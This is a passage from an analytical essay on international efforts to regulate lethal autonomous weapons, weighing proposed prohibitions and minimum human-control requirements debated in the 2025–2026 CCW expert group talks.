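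A government can feel pressure to remove human operators even if it is wrong about what its rival has done. If the United States believes that Russia has removed the operator, it has a reason to do the same, and Russia can't easily prove otherwise when neither country has agreed to a standard or disclosed its practice. Some national rules may still get stricter. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, July 2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules in this area, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

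The first half of the fourth premise is well supported, since national policies already differ on the same munition. The second half, that control will weaken, is plausible but not proven. The ICRC reports that constraints are loosening, which fits the prediction, but there is no public data from enough countries to show that control is weakening overall. The argument requires only the more cautious claim that, without a common minimum, States have reasons to weaken control and no reliable way to find out whether others have.

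### Would a written minimum make things worse?

Someone who accepts the cautious premise may still prefer to leave the minimum unwritten. Diplomats have a good reason to value ambiguity, because it keeps rival States negotiating with each other. Singapore warned that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the States with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out, and South Korea also wanted all major States in the process. The GGE's success in September seems to support the case for ambiguity. Türkiye could accept a requirement of control and human judgement because it could record its own understanding of what that meant.

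Ambiguity helped produce that agreement, but once everyone has joined, an ambiguous minimum gives them little to rely on. Austria's warning about a "myriad" of national approaches applies here, because governments can keep their incompatible approaches and give them all the same name. Austria also argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would not solve the outstanding issues. This seems right where governments know what they disagree about, as States A and B do, but more time would help where they lack facts, such as how often operators catch errors.

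A text could also leave the choice of control measures open while making it clear that a commander must be able to limit the weapon's effects. Rival armed forces need secrecy and flexibility mainly in their choice of measures. If a rival would leave the negotiations over the clear requirement, keeping it there would mean making that requirement vague or dropping it, and other States should at least know that they are making this serious concession.

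A more troubling worry is that States will treat a written minimum as the most they have to do. The 2026 elements give this worry some support. Brazil complained that the GGE had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability that had appeared in every earlier version of the rolling text. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for a person to authorise material changes to the mission or its targets. The US directive goes further than the elements in at least one respect, because it requires new reviews of substantially changed weapons. A future administration that wanted to drop those reviews could point out that 128 States had agreed on control without them.

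No clause can stop a government from making that argument. Panama told the preparatory meeting that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing legal obligations, but this protects only the law, not national policies that go beyond it. Still, leaving the minimum unwritten does not keep standards high, because a government looking for an excuse can already cite its least careful rival, or claim that an unseen rival is even less careful. A low common minimum would at least rule out some conduct, and States can raise it later, as they did with the mines protocol in 1996. The danger is greatest when a text presents a partial list as everything that control requires. States that already do more would then have good reason to reject the text.

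India wanted any rules to keep pace with rapid technological change, and the Chair told Reuters in March 2026 that waiting could leave States "overtaken by technological developments". CSIS gives an example of how a definition might become outdated. People usually think of the drone or missile as the autonomous weapon, but software that coordinates hundreds of drones may soon choose their targets too. A rule that regulated only the drone or missile would then fail to cover the choice of targets.

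CSIS's own proposal shows that definitions don't have to become outdated this way. It covers the new software by keeping most of the Pentagon's existing definition and applying it to any agent, not only to munitions. Definitions based on what a weapon does last longer than those based on its parts. A duty to anticipate and limit effects should last longer still, because it doesn't depend on the weapon's function or its parts.

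The objection is correct about lists of techniques and approved testing methods, which will become outdated faster. An annual review like the one the White House ordered is a sensible way to keep such details current. But other governments need the purpose of control to stay the same while the methods change, because they cannot plan around a government that can change everything every year, including the basic requirement.

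### How to tell whether practice is raising the standard

Supporters of national minimums could win much of this argument with evidence. A government could publish how many autonomous weapons it had reviewed, how many it had rejected or restricted, and how many had gone ahead under a waiver. National policy would appear to be working if waivers stayed rare and reviewers regularly responded to tests by shortening the searches a weapon may make, but not if emergency waivers became routine or exemptions spread from missile defence to weapons that attack people.

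Data on how operators perform would reveal more than a count of human approvals. An army could insert false targets into exercises and record how often crews rejected them, how much time they had and what information they used. If crews rejected nine out of ten false targets when they had two minutes, but only two out of ten when they had twenty seconds, the army could raise its standard by giving them more time or restricting the weapon to places where errors would do less harm. It would not raise its standard by keeping the twenty-second limit and continuing to report that a human had approved every strike.

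Another test is how governments respond to mistakes, particularly those that kill foreign civilians. If the standard is rising, governments should be investigating these mistakes as seriously as the United States and Britain investigated the Patriot shootdowns, changing the weapon or how they use it, and telling others enough to avoid repeating the error. Different armed forces should also be starting to impose similar limits on similar weapons without first having a disaster of their own.

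The exchanges that India and the United States favour could produce much of this evidence without exposing source code or operational plans. The experts' new mandate covers 2027 and 2028, which gives governments time to begin. If governments compared refusal rates, search limits and waivers, and the stricter practices spread, the fourth premise would look much weaker. But States A and B could both take part and keep their one-hour and nine-hour limits if governments exchanged only general descriptions of their commitment to human control.

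## The options for redlines

State B could learn from exchanges of practice how quickly traffic changes in the hills, but data would not settle whether some weapons or uses are unacceptable however carefully people control them. States would have to decide that by agreeing on redlines. Four of the main proposals would prohibit weapons or uses of certain kinds: those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, those that inherently lack human control, those that target people, and those that meet a set of criteria from China. Another proposal would stop States from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

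The proposals overlap a good deal, and some would add almost nothing to what IHL already prohibits. The ban on targeting people would go furthest beyond what governments agree the law requires, which is probably one reason it is missing from the GGE's text.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of LAWS if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This test applied to the circumstances of each use, so a munition could fail it over a town even if the same munition passed over an empty desert.

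Two bans in the draft restated older law. The first prohibited weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason, and the second prohibited attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Both rules apply to all weapons, so they do little to identify the particular dangers of autonomous ones.

The ban on unforeseeable effects comes closer, but what it covers depends on what "anticipated" means. The word has to refer to the range of possible outcomes. If it required a commander to know which object the weapon would strike and when, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon, because not knowing this is part of what makes a weapon autonomous. Suppose a commander sends a munition against aircraft parked on a walled military airfield. She can't say which aircraft it will hit, but it should be enough that she knows everything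 inside the wall that it might hit and that it cannot search outside.

The "and" in the draft could also be read to mean that the ban applies only when a user can neither anticipate nor limit a weapon's effects. Under that reading, a commander could send a drone into a crowded city district if engineers could reliably confine it there, even if nobody could say what it would attack. The ICRC links the paragraph to the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, which suggests a stricter reading, under which a use is prohibited if either ability is missing. Drafters could remove the doubt by writing "cannot be anticipated or cannot be limited".

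A harder case is a swarm that attacked only military vehicles in nineteen of twenty test missions. In the other mission it attacked a farm building, and its engineers never found out why. Its users can anticipate failures in a statistical sense, because they know roughly how often they happen. But they can't avoid the conditions that cause a failure, because they don't know what those conditions are. They can limit the harm only by using the swarm where there is nothing civilian to hit. The ban would therefore allow it over a naval battle but not over farmland, which seems right.

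#### Does this add anything to existing law?

Human Rights Watch told the Chair in January 2026 that this ban and the paragraphs around it "largely reiterate existing international humanitarian law". The words "as required by IHL" make that hard to dispute. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is already indiscriminate if it uses a means of combat whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

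Unlike Article 51, the draft mentions anticipating the effects. This changes nothing for the ICRC, which already reads IHL as requiring users to predict what a weapon will do. It could matter to a government that thinks the law regulates only results, because under the draft, using a weapon that nobody understood would be a violation even if the results happened to be lawful. But that government could answer that IHL, as it reads it, does not require anticipation, so the qualifier removes the new requirement and the ban adds least for the governments that read IHL most narrowly.

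A redline against weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate may still be useful in practice. A reviewer applying it would ask for different test results from one who asks only whether a weapon is "indiscriminate". Other governments could also cite the agreed wording when they object to a careless use.

The ban has the broadest support of the five proposals, partly because it demands little. The ICRC called it essential to retain the ban, and even Russia, which opposes additional prohibitions, joined the consensus on the 2026 report. The main objection comes from organisations that want more, but a restatement does not stop States from agreeing on more specific bans later. A News reports that the ICRC again called for a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons after the Review Conference. Because that prohibition would cover a kind of weapon, a government could apply it in the laboratory,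 before there was any attack to assess.

### Weapons that inherently lack human control

Human Rights Watch also asked in January for an explicit ban on "systems that inherently lack meaningful human control". It was equally willing to use the Chair's phrase at the time, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because it cared more about the test than its wording. The draft already included an instruction for States to ensure such control, but Human Rights Watch objected that the text did not make clear that weapons without it should be prohibited.

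Ireland had proposed a similar ban in 2025, on systems over which people cannot exercise appropriate control and judgement. The civil society coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). France has adopted something close to this as national policy, banning fully autonomous lethal weapons for itself but permitting "partially autonomous" ones, according to Rabechault and Zamora's AFP report *'A moral red line'?*. A French admiral told them that a commander always keeps "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the operational context.

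#### Is the test circular?

If "meaningful" control means enough control to make a weapon acceptable, the ban prohibits unacceptable weapons but gives no help in recognising them. The French admiral's "appropriate control" has the same problem unless France says what the control must achieve.

Defining control independently avoids the circularity but seems to make the proposal redundant. The obvious definition of control is the ability to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Users would then lack control exactly when they could not anticipate and limit those effects, and a separate ban already covers such cases.

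A ban on weapons without human control is worth having alongside a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects if States believe that people must make the judgements the law requires. If States care only about effects, it adds very little. Suppose an army has software that applies the rules on attacks at least as well as a good officer, and leaves it to choose its own targets in a province for a month. The army might be able to anticipate the results, in the sense that nearly every strike would be lawful, and to limit them to the province, but nobody would have judged any particular attack or set of attacks. A ban on weapons without human control would prohibit this weapon, while a ban on unforeseeable effects might permit it.

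The word "inherently" raises a separate problem, because almost any weapon can be controlled in some circumstances. An army could release even a badly understood swarm for one minute over an empty desert. If one controllable use were enough to exempt a weapon, the ban would cover almost nothing, but it would cover nearly everything if one uncontrollable use were enough to prohibit a weapon. States could borrow the test of normal or expected use, which IHL already applies to weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Under that test, a swarm built to fight in cities would not be exempt just because it was harmless over a desert.

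It can also be hard to say what "the system" is. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the GGE's adopted description of a LAWS as a combination of weapons and components "operating together". In a military network, one sensor may detect a possible target, another may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say beforehand which components make up the weapon. An inspector looking for an inherent lack of control might then find nothing wrong with any single component.

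The United States objected to the Chair's phrase about human judgement and control because States would interpret it differently. That objection is stronger against a prohibition, because a vague one could make a weapon unlawful altogether. Human Rights Watch can reply that the draft clarified the phrase by listing measures such as limits on area, duration and types of target. A ban on weapons that could never meet those requirements in their expected use would be reasonably clear, though its strength would depend on the requirements.

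### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's August 2026 working paper proposed a new paragraph, 35 bis, which would prohibit developing and using LAWS "in all circumstances" if they are designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

This ban would cover both a drone that searches a trench for the shape or body heat of soldiers and a gun that fires at anyone who enters a field. It would apply to the drone even if an operator had limited it to ten minutes or every soldier in the trench was a lawful target.

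Part of the ICRC's wording comes from the law on mines. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines defines them as mines designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The CCW's amended mines protocol has a similar definition but covers only mines "primarily" designed to do this, which leaves room for argument about mines with more than one purpose. The ICRC left that word out and covered use as well as design, so an army couldn't escape its proposed ban by buying a drone designed to hunt tanks and loading it with a target profile for soldiers.

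Paragraph 35 bis may not ban ordinary anti-personnel mines, despite its resemblance to the mine-ban treaty. It applies only to LAWS, which under the GGE's description must be able to identify and select a target. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Rabechault and Zamora that anti-personnel mines count as autonomous weapons because a footstep can set them off. But if the United States is right that a contact mine does not identify a target, the ban would not cover ordinary mines. It would probably cover a mine with a camera and software that distinguishes people from deer. The scope of the ban matters to countries that still use anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine-ban treaty and would resist a second one.

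#### Surrendering and wounded fighters

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violating IHL. The risk concerns soldiers as well as civilians, because IHL protects a soldier who clearly surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. He may still be in the same uniform and the same place, with his rifle beside him, so a target profile based on those features would still match him. The ICRC also mentions the rule against denying quarter, which forbids combatants to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may come close to breaking that rule in practice.

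A drone that hunts individuals comes close enough for a human operator to see someone surrender, and the operator would then have to hold his fire. An army that removed the operator could still pursue a particular man but could no longer notice that he had given up. Defenders of these weapons can point out that an artillery shell can't recognise surrender either, but gunners fire at a position for a short time, usually from too far away to see who has raised his hands.

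This argument depends on what sensors and software can do. If tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender and serious wounds better than soldiers do, the argument would no longer support a ban "in all circumstances". It supports a ban until then, so a State that favoured the ban for this reason alone could ask for a review clause.

#### Policing

The ICRC expects that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would also be used outside the military. Once manufacturers had developed them, police forces and border guards might want them too. International human rights law allows force in law enforcement only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that fires when it detects a person does not first try alternatives such as giving a warning, waiting or calling for help.

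Critics who accept all of this could still ask why States should restrict armies in order to restrain police, when a law could ban the weapons in policing but allow them in war. The ICRC answers that weapons spread from one setting to another, so a ban on development is safer than one that depends on who uses them. This precautionary argument is weaker for States that reliably keep military equipment from their police.

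This argument has also become harder to make in the GGE. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted 2026 report narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. The text now largely excludes human rights law, which is the basis for the policing argument.

#### Proliferation

The ICRC says experience with other weapons shows that States and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse anti-personnel weapons in ways that lead to more violations. Before the Review Conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless States prohibited them, Anews reports.

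An armed group that already murders civilians will not obey a treaty. A ban would have to limit the group's supply of the banned weapons, by giving arms companies less reason to build them and leaving armies with fewer to lose or sell. That might make a substantial difference for a sophisticated weapon that only a few companies can produce, but it would help much less with a commercial drone that someone modifies in a workshop with freely available image-recognition software.

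Paragraph 35 bis covers developing and using the weapons but, oddly, not owning or transferring them. If preventing proliferation is a main reason for the ban, the ban should explicitly prohibit States from selling the weapons.

#### Dignity and bias

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". In November the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said no machine should have "the power to decide whether a human being survives or dies", as quoted in The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*.

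This argument, unlike the argument from surrender, would still hold if the software improved. It would not persuade someone who agrees with Susanne Burri that a programmed machine shows a person no more disrespect than a lion does. It also has little support in the 2026 report. According to Human Rights Watch, delegations cut the report's reference to ethical considerations.

Human Rights Watch also cites algorithmic bias. Software trained on unrepresentative images may be worse at telling farmers from fighters in some countries than in others, or may mistake members of one ethnic group for combatants more often. Under the December draft, States were to prevent and mitigate unintended bias as much as possible. If that worked well enough, bias would justify testing rather than a ban. But a fighter without a uniform often looks exactly like a civilian, and in those cases no set of training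 images can teach software to tell them apart.

#### A crewed tank

Suppose a munition searches for one model of enemy tank, which has a crew of three. A strike will probably kill all three. Paragraph 35 bis would not prohibit this, because the target profile represents a tank. The ICRC evidently intends this result, since the same working paper lists tanks and warships among the targets for which the risk of hitting something civilian is significantly lower.

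This is awkward for the argument from dignity. If it degrades a man for a machine process to select him for death while he walks beside his tank, it is hard to see why it would no longer degrade him once he climbs in. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more consistent, because their model depends on whether there are people in or at the target. One could reply that the crew's deaths are incidental because the weapon never classifies them as people to kill, but the people who launched it know that the tank has a crew.

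The argument from surrender explains the distinction much better. A tank is still a military object when its crew wants to surrender, but the crew can leave it and will then no longer match the target profile. The distinction isn't perfect, because the weapon may still kill a wounded driver who can't get out, but it reflects a real difference in what the sensors have to detect.

The wording of 35 bis is unclear for weapons that target motorcycles. If a drone recognises a military motorcycle only when it has a rider, its profile seems to represent a person as well as a vehicle, and the ban would apply. If the drone recognises the engine and frame alone, the ban might not apply, although every moving motorcycle has a rider. A manufacturer could use the second description in its paperwork. States would need to say that a profile represents a person whenever the weapon relies on human features,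 or when its users expect it to find the object only with a person in plain view.

#### A guarded perimeter

Suppose an army protects an ammunition store with an automatic gun. The store has two fences, with warning signs in several languages, and the gun fires at anybody who crosses the inner one. The gun never moves, its range ends at the wall, and civilians have no reason to be there.

This is probably the best case for an autonomous weapon that targets people. Its users can anticipate its effects and limit them in space, so it might well pass a test based on effects, but paragraph 35 bis would still prohibit it.

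There is a reason for the ban even here. The person who crosses the fence could be a deserter hoping to surrender, a child chasing a dog or a confused patient from a nearby hospital. These cases would be rare, but each would require a judgement that the gun can't make. The army could keep the fences, sensors and gun and require a guard to look at the camera and decide whether to fire. It would have to pay for more guards, and an enemy who cut the cable could disable the gun. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a store near a town, but they might cause a small outpost to fall in a massed night attack.

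The wording would also allow an automatic gun that fired only at vehicles breaking through the gate. An intruder would be safer on foot than in a car. Supporters of the ban would have to rely on other rules to protect the driver, such as a limit on which objects an autonomous weapon may attack.

#### Who supports the ban, and what it might cost

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots all want this prohibition. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, which discusses the September 2025 text, calls the prohibition critical for protecting civilians but concedes that States are unlikely to fill the gap soon. After the Review Conference, the ICRC renewed its case in a 2026 blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, which calls a ban urgent.

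Support among governments is harder to measure. The October 2026 UN resolution that 163 States supported called only for negotiations. According to The New Arab, the countries that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. A government can want negotiations and still oppose this particular ban, so the vote is weak evidence of how many governments support paragraph 35 bis.

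Perhaps the most serious objection is that the alternatives may be worse. An army that cannot use a drone to find the armed men in a village may shell the village. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce the negative impact of using force. If that were true of a particular anti-personnel drone, a ban would lead to more deaths.

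Part of the reply is that the army could instead use a drone that a person controls, and that IHL might prohibit the shelling anyway. This reply is weaker where jamming makes remote control impossible and the defenders are lawful targets in a trench, because the ban would then sometimes remove the more precise weapon. Supporters of the ban have to argue that this loss is smaller than the harm from errors, misuse and proliferation if the weapons become common. That seems likely with current technology, because sensors can detect little about a person's status, but nobody has the data to prove it.

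A ban could also lead armies to have people approve attacks without exercising judgement. Software could find and rank the people to attack, and an officer could press a button for each. The weapon would no longer be autonomous, although the officer might contribute almost nothing. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked how anyone could ensure that operators exercise their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said that the United States attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, in a war where software helped to generate targets. A single officer reviewing that many around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. A redline against autonomous attacks on people needs some requirement about the quality of human judgement, or armies could comply with it while changing very little.

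### China's five criteria

China's 2022 working paper takes a very different approach. It describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately (whatever the conditions, setting or target), and can learn beyond what people expected.

China says unacceptable weapons should include these five features, but it does not limit the list to them. This most naturally means that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five.

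Each extra requirement can only narrow the ban. If each of five features appeared in half of a hundred imaginary weapon designs, independently of the others, about three designs would have all five. Real features tend to occur together, so the exact figure means little.

Such a ban would not cover the radar-hunting munition without a communications link, which is arguably reasonable because that weapon has some lawful uses. But China's criteria would also not prohibit a drone that flies over a town and attacks anything warm, with no way to call it back, if its software never changes after launch. That drone has four of the five features but does not learn.

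A manufacturer could easily exploit this by freezing the software of a weapon that learns, or by fitting a stop button that works only within a few hundred metres of the launcher. Either change could take the weapon out of the prohibited category without helping anybody in the town.

The most serious problem with China's five criteria is the requirement that a weapon kill indiscriminately. IHL already prohibits the use of indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they learn or can be stopped. Any weapon that meets all five criteria is therefore already illegal to use, and a ban on its use would add nothing to the law. A ban on developing such weapons could add something, but no responsible army should want them.

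The list also fails if its features are read as alternatives, because lethality alone would then prohibit rifles. A more promising version would prohibit a weapon that is lethal, is uncontrolled throughout its task, and has any one of the other three features. That would cover the heat-seeking drone, and it might also cover the sixty-second desert munition, because nobody can stop that munition once it starts. The criteria about stopping and learning describe features that are sometimes dangerous, so they suit limits on use better than absolute bans.

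The main attraction of China's proposal is political, because major powers might agree to a ban too narrow to threaten weapons they already have. China told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it supported the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the CCW. A narrow ban could be a worthwhile first step if States also regulated everything outside it, and China's paper leaves room for this with its separate category of acceptable weapons. The danger is that a government would treat any weapon that does not meet all five criteria as permitted. If States used the criteria in a text, they would at least need to state there that failing to meet one does not make a weapon permitted.

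### Making and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully

Most existing rules about indiscriminate weapons concern their use. Under the December 2025 draft, states were also to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that could not be used in compliance with IHL. They could keep or obtain the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards.

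A ban on manufacturing or selling autonomous weapons goes further legally than a ban on using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires weapon reviews but does not expressly prohibit a State from manufacturing or selling a weapon that fails one. An inspector can also look for a factory or a shipment in peacetime, whereas evidence of how a weapon selected its target may disappear in the attack.

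The ban would nonetheless cover few weapons, because few weapons have no lawful use. If a company sold the nine-hour radar-hunting munition to a government that had said it would use it over crowded cities, the draft would allow the sale. Someone could lawfully use the munition over an empty desert, so it isn't a weapon that "cannot" comply with IHL. United Nations records show that Armenia wanted the text to address the risks of transfers, including diversion to unintended users, but the deleted paragraph would have done little about weapons like this one. A rule for these sales would have to take account of the buyer as well as the weapon.

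Software makes the ban harder to apply. A drone might be lawful with one set of recognition software and unlawful with another, and a seller could ship the drone first and send the software later. If the networked combinations that EJIL: Talk! describes count as weapons, a State could transfer the sensors to one buyer and the launchers to another without transferring a complete system. Limiting the training exception to a minimum quantity makes sense for mines, but a single copy of a program can equip a thousand drones.

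#### Why the Chair removed it

On 3 September 2026, the day before the GGE finished, the Chair announced that he had removed the paragraph, which had attracted much attention and gone through many versions. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. The Chair thought "should" would also be a problem because it risked weakening States' existing obligations. He said the matter might become part of future negotiations on an instrument.

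Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but were prepared to work with the rest of the text. Brazil expected future work to resolve the issue. None of the opponents of "shall" gave a detailed argument in that exchange. One of their concerns may have been the one Türkiye raised the following day, when, according to United Nations records, it insisted that nothing in the report should affect States' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

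That concern seems weak against the December wording. A weapon that nobody can use lawfully has no legitimate military purpose except to help an army learn to defend against it, and the exception covered that. The concern is stronger if a government fears that others will dispute which weapons belong in the class and accuse its companies of breaking the law while a design is still changing.

The Chair's difficulty with the verb also points to a disagreement about existing law. Elsewhere in the text, delegations accepted "must", which Türkiye understood to refer only to obligations that each State already had. If every delegation had believed that States already have a duty not to manufacture or transfer such weapons, "must" would have been an obvious choice here too. Its absence suggests that some delegations did not believe this duty existed, or did not want to admit that it did.

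### What the 2026 elements kept

The July 2026 draft had prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. Paragraph 32 covered effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. The Chair deleted paragraph 34, on making and transferring weapons, on 3 September, and a different provision, based on the Convention's preamble, took its number. Paragraph numbers in the July draft therefore do not reliably match those in the adopted text.

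The general bans appear to have survived in some form. When the Chair listed his main changes on 3 September, he did not include the ban on unforeseeable effects. A week later, he presented the adopted report and said that it affirmed IHL and "related prohibitions". Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. This evidence does not show that the December wording survived intact, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental.

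The adopted elements contain no ban on targeting people. The ICRC had criticised the July draft for lacking one and was still asking States for one after the Review Conference. The elements make human control a requirement rather than the separate prohibition that Human Rights Watch wanted. The final text also has no references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, so it has less than the December draft on weapons that nobody has used yet.

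The surviving prohibitions are those that require the least of States beyond existing IHL. This fits a process in which one objection could block the text, but it means that the prohibition tier of the two-tier approach adds little to existing law so far. If States wanted to add only one redline in the next two years, the ban on targeting people would change the most and would be among the easiest to check, provided they settled the wording on vehicles and sales. A ban on weapons without human control could follow once States agreed on what control requires. States would need to rewrite China's criteria to make them worth adopting.

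| Redline | Breadth | Clarity | Support | Place in the 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Any weapon, but only in some uses | Moderate; users must judge the range of effects | Broadest; ICRC calls it essential | Apparently kept, in some form |
| Inherent lack of human control | Narrow or wide, depending on whether expected use counts | Low until States define control | Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots; Ireland proposed a similar ban | Control is a requirement, with no separate ban |
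| Targeting people | Wide; covers anti-personnel uses even in defence | High for sentry guns, lower for some vehicles | ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 | Absent |
| China's five criteria | Very narrow, because a weapon needs all five | Low to moderate; "learning" and "control" need definitions | China | Absent |
| Making or transferring weapons with no lawful use | Few weapons, but covers production, stocks and sales | Moderate for hardware, low for software | Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted its removal | Removed on 3 September |

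## Minimum requirements for the weapons that remain permitted

The prohibitions that the GGE kept in 2026 add little to IHL, so any extra protection has to come mainly from what States require of the weapons that stay legal. These weapons include the frigate's missile defence, the radar-hunting munition and the drones over the town, at least in some uses. Most of the proposed requirements would require people to assess the attack, limit the operation, authorise any changes and be able to stop it. The rest concern technical qualities such as reliability.

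### Where the list comes from

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, is an early, systematic account of such measures. SIPRI and the ICRC published it together after an expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues were concerned that autonomy distances a decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding. They sorted the measures that can reduce or compensate for this distance into three classes.

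Controls on the *parameters of use* restrict the weapon's task, its types of target, and where and how long it operates. They also include fail-safe mechanisms and ways to deactivate the weapon. Controls on the *environment* keep civilians out of the area during the operation, or confine the weapon to places without civilians. Controls through *human–machine interaction* let the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

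The study concluded that States need a combination of the three. It also expected some measures to apply in all circumstances and others to depend on the context. Six years later, the GGE was still arguing about which measures belonged in each group.

The GGE's list draws mostly on the first class. The ICRC, which co-wrote the study, has pressed for many of the same measures in Geneva, which probably explains some of the resemblance. None of the measures in the December 2025 rolling text requires anyone to supervise the weapon, and the closest thing to a control on the environment is a "defined perimeter". A requirement to supervise would have been hard to include because several delegations already suspected the text of requiring continuous control. The lack of one matters a great deal for drones in a town, though little for a munition over an empty desert.

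### How the wording changed

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two rolling texts from the last year of the talks, dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. The Chair circulated a draft report on 7 July, then additional suggestions, and a revised draft on 3 September. The measures moved each time. They were in paragraph 7 of Box III in December, paragraph 36 in July, paragraph 38 in the suggestions that delegations debated on 1 September, and paragraph 37 in the revised draft of 3 September. By 4 September they were back in paragraph 36 but with different letters, so "paragraph 36(d)" means deactivation in the July draft and mission parameters in the text that Türkiye discussed just before adoption.

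| Requirement | Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Adopted report, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessment in a responsible chain of command | Box III, 7A; mentions ethical considerations | 36(a); still mentions them | Apparently kept, without ethical considerations |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and scale | Box III, 7B; perimeter in 7E | 36(b) | Apparently kept |
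| Limit on the number of engagements | Box III, 7B | 36(b) | Probably absent |
| Restriction to military targets | Box III, 7E: "military objects" | Absent | Probably absent |
| Human authority over mission parameters | Box III, 7C | 36(c) | 36(d) shortly before adoption; apparently weaker |
| Deactivation | Box III, 7D; self-destruction is an alternative | 36(d) | Apparently kept |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No such words; Box IV, 4 covers understanding the weapon | 39(c) | Removed |

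The evidence for the last column varies in strength. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not refer to ethical considerations or to any of the four technical qualities. It does not report that the general limits or deactivation were removed, and according to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told the preparatory meeting that the report contains "relevant measures" for exercising control, so the general limits and deactivation probably survived. The Chair had left out the number of engagements by 1 September, and did not mention restoring it when he presented his revised draft. France later named reviews of modified systems as another gap.

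### A person who assesses the attack

A human assessment should ensure that someone applies the rules on attacks to the specific weapon and mission. In the December text of the GGE on LAWS, this assessment covered in particular the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. An officer launching the radar-hunting munition would have to consider whether enemy radars are lawful targets and which other signals the software might misidentify as radars.

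Some delegations wanted the text to require less. According to the United Nations transcript, China called "responsible" a subjective judgement but was willing to be flexible about the word. It also said that legal obligations are internal affairs on which there can be no uniform standard, and it proposed deleting the detail about the weapon's functions. Israel wanted to keep only the sentence on the chain of command.

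Israel's version would require almost nothing, because any organised army has a chain of command. China's objection to "responsible" is also weak. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, to which China is a party, already requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates.

Even a compulsory assessment can become a formality. An officer who has seen no test results might sign a form that planning software has filled in. When several people share the assessment, each may also leave it to the others. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a partial remedy that would at least let investigators know whom to question. They would have placed the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", Article 57's wording, and required those people to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects.

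### Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks

The operational limits keep the weapon's use within the conditions the person assessed. Limiting target types excludes objects the commander has not considered, and limiting the area reduces what else the weapon might encounter. A shorter search leaves less time for the situation to change. Limiting the number of engagements restricts how much damage a mistake can do before somebody notices it.

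Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of a swarm's attacks hits the wrong kind of vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 19 per cent over four attacks and about 87 per cent over forty. Real errors are likely to cluster, because a swarm that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably do the same with the next. Requiring a person to reauthorise the swarm after four attacks would not prevent the first error, but it could stop the swarm from repeating it after the fourth attack.

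Norway used much the same reasoning when it asked the Chair to restore the number of engagements to the text. It accepted that "scale of operation" already covers the number but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the number restored, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. Norway's argument seems better, since a government could otherwise take "scale" to mean only how many weapons it launches. The frigate's captain would need to be able to set a high cap, though, because a missile that arrived after the last permitted interception could sink the ship.

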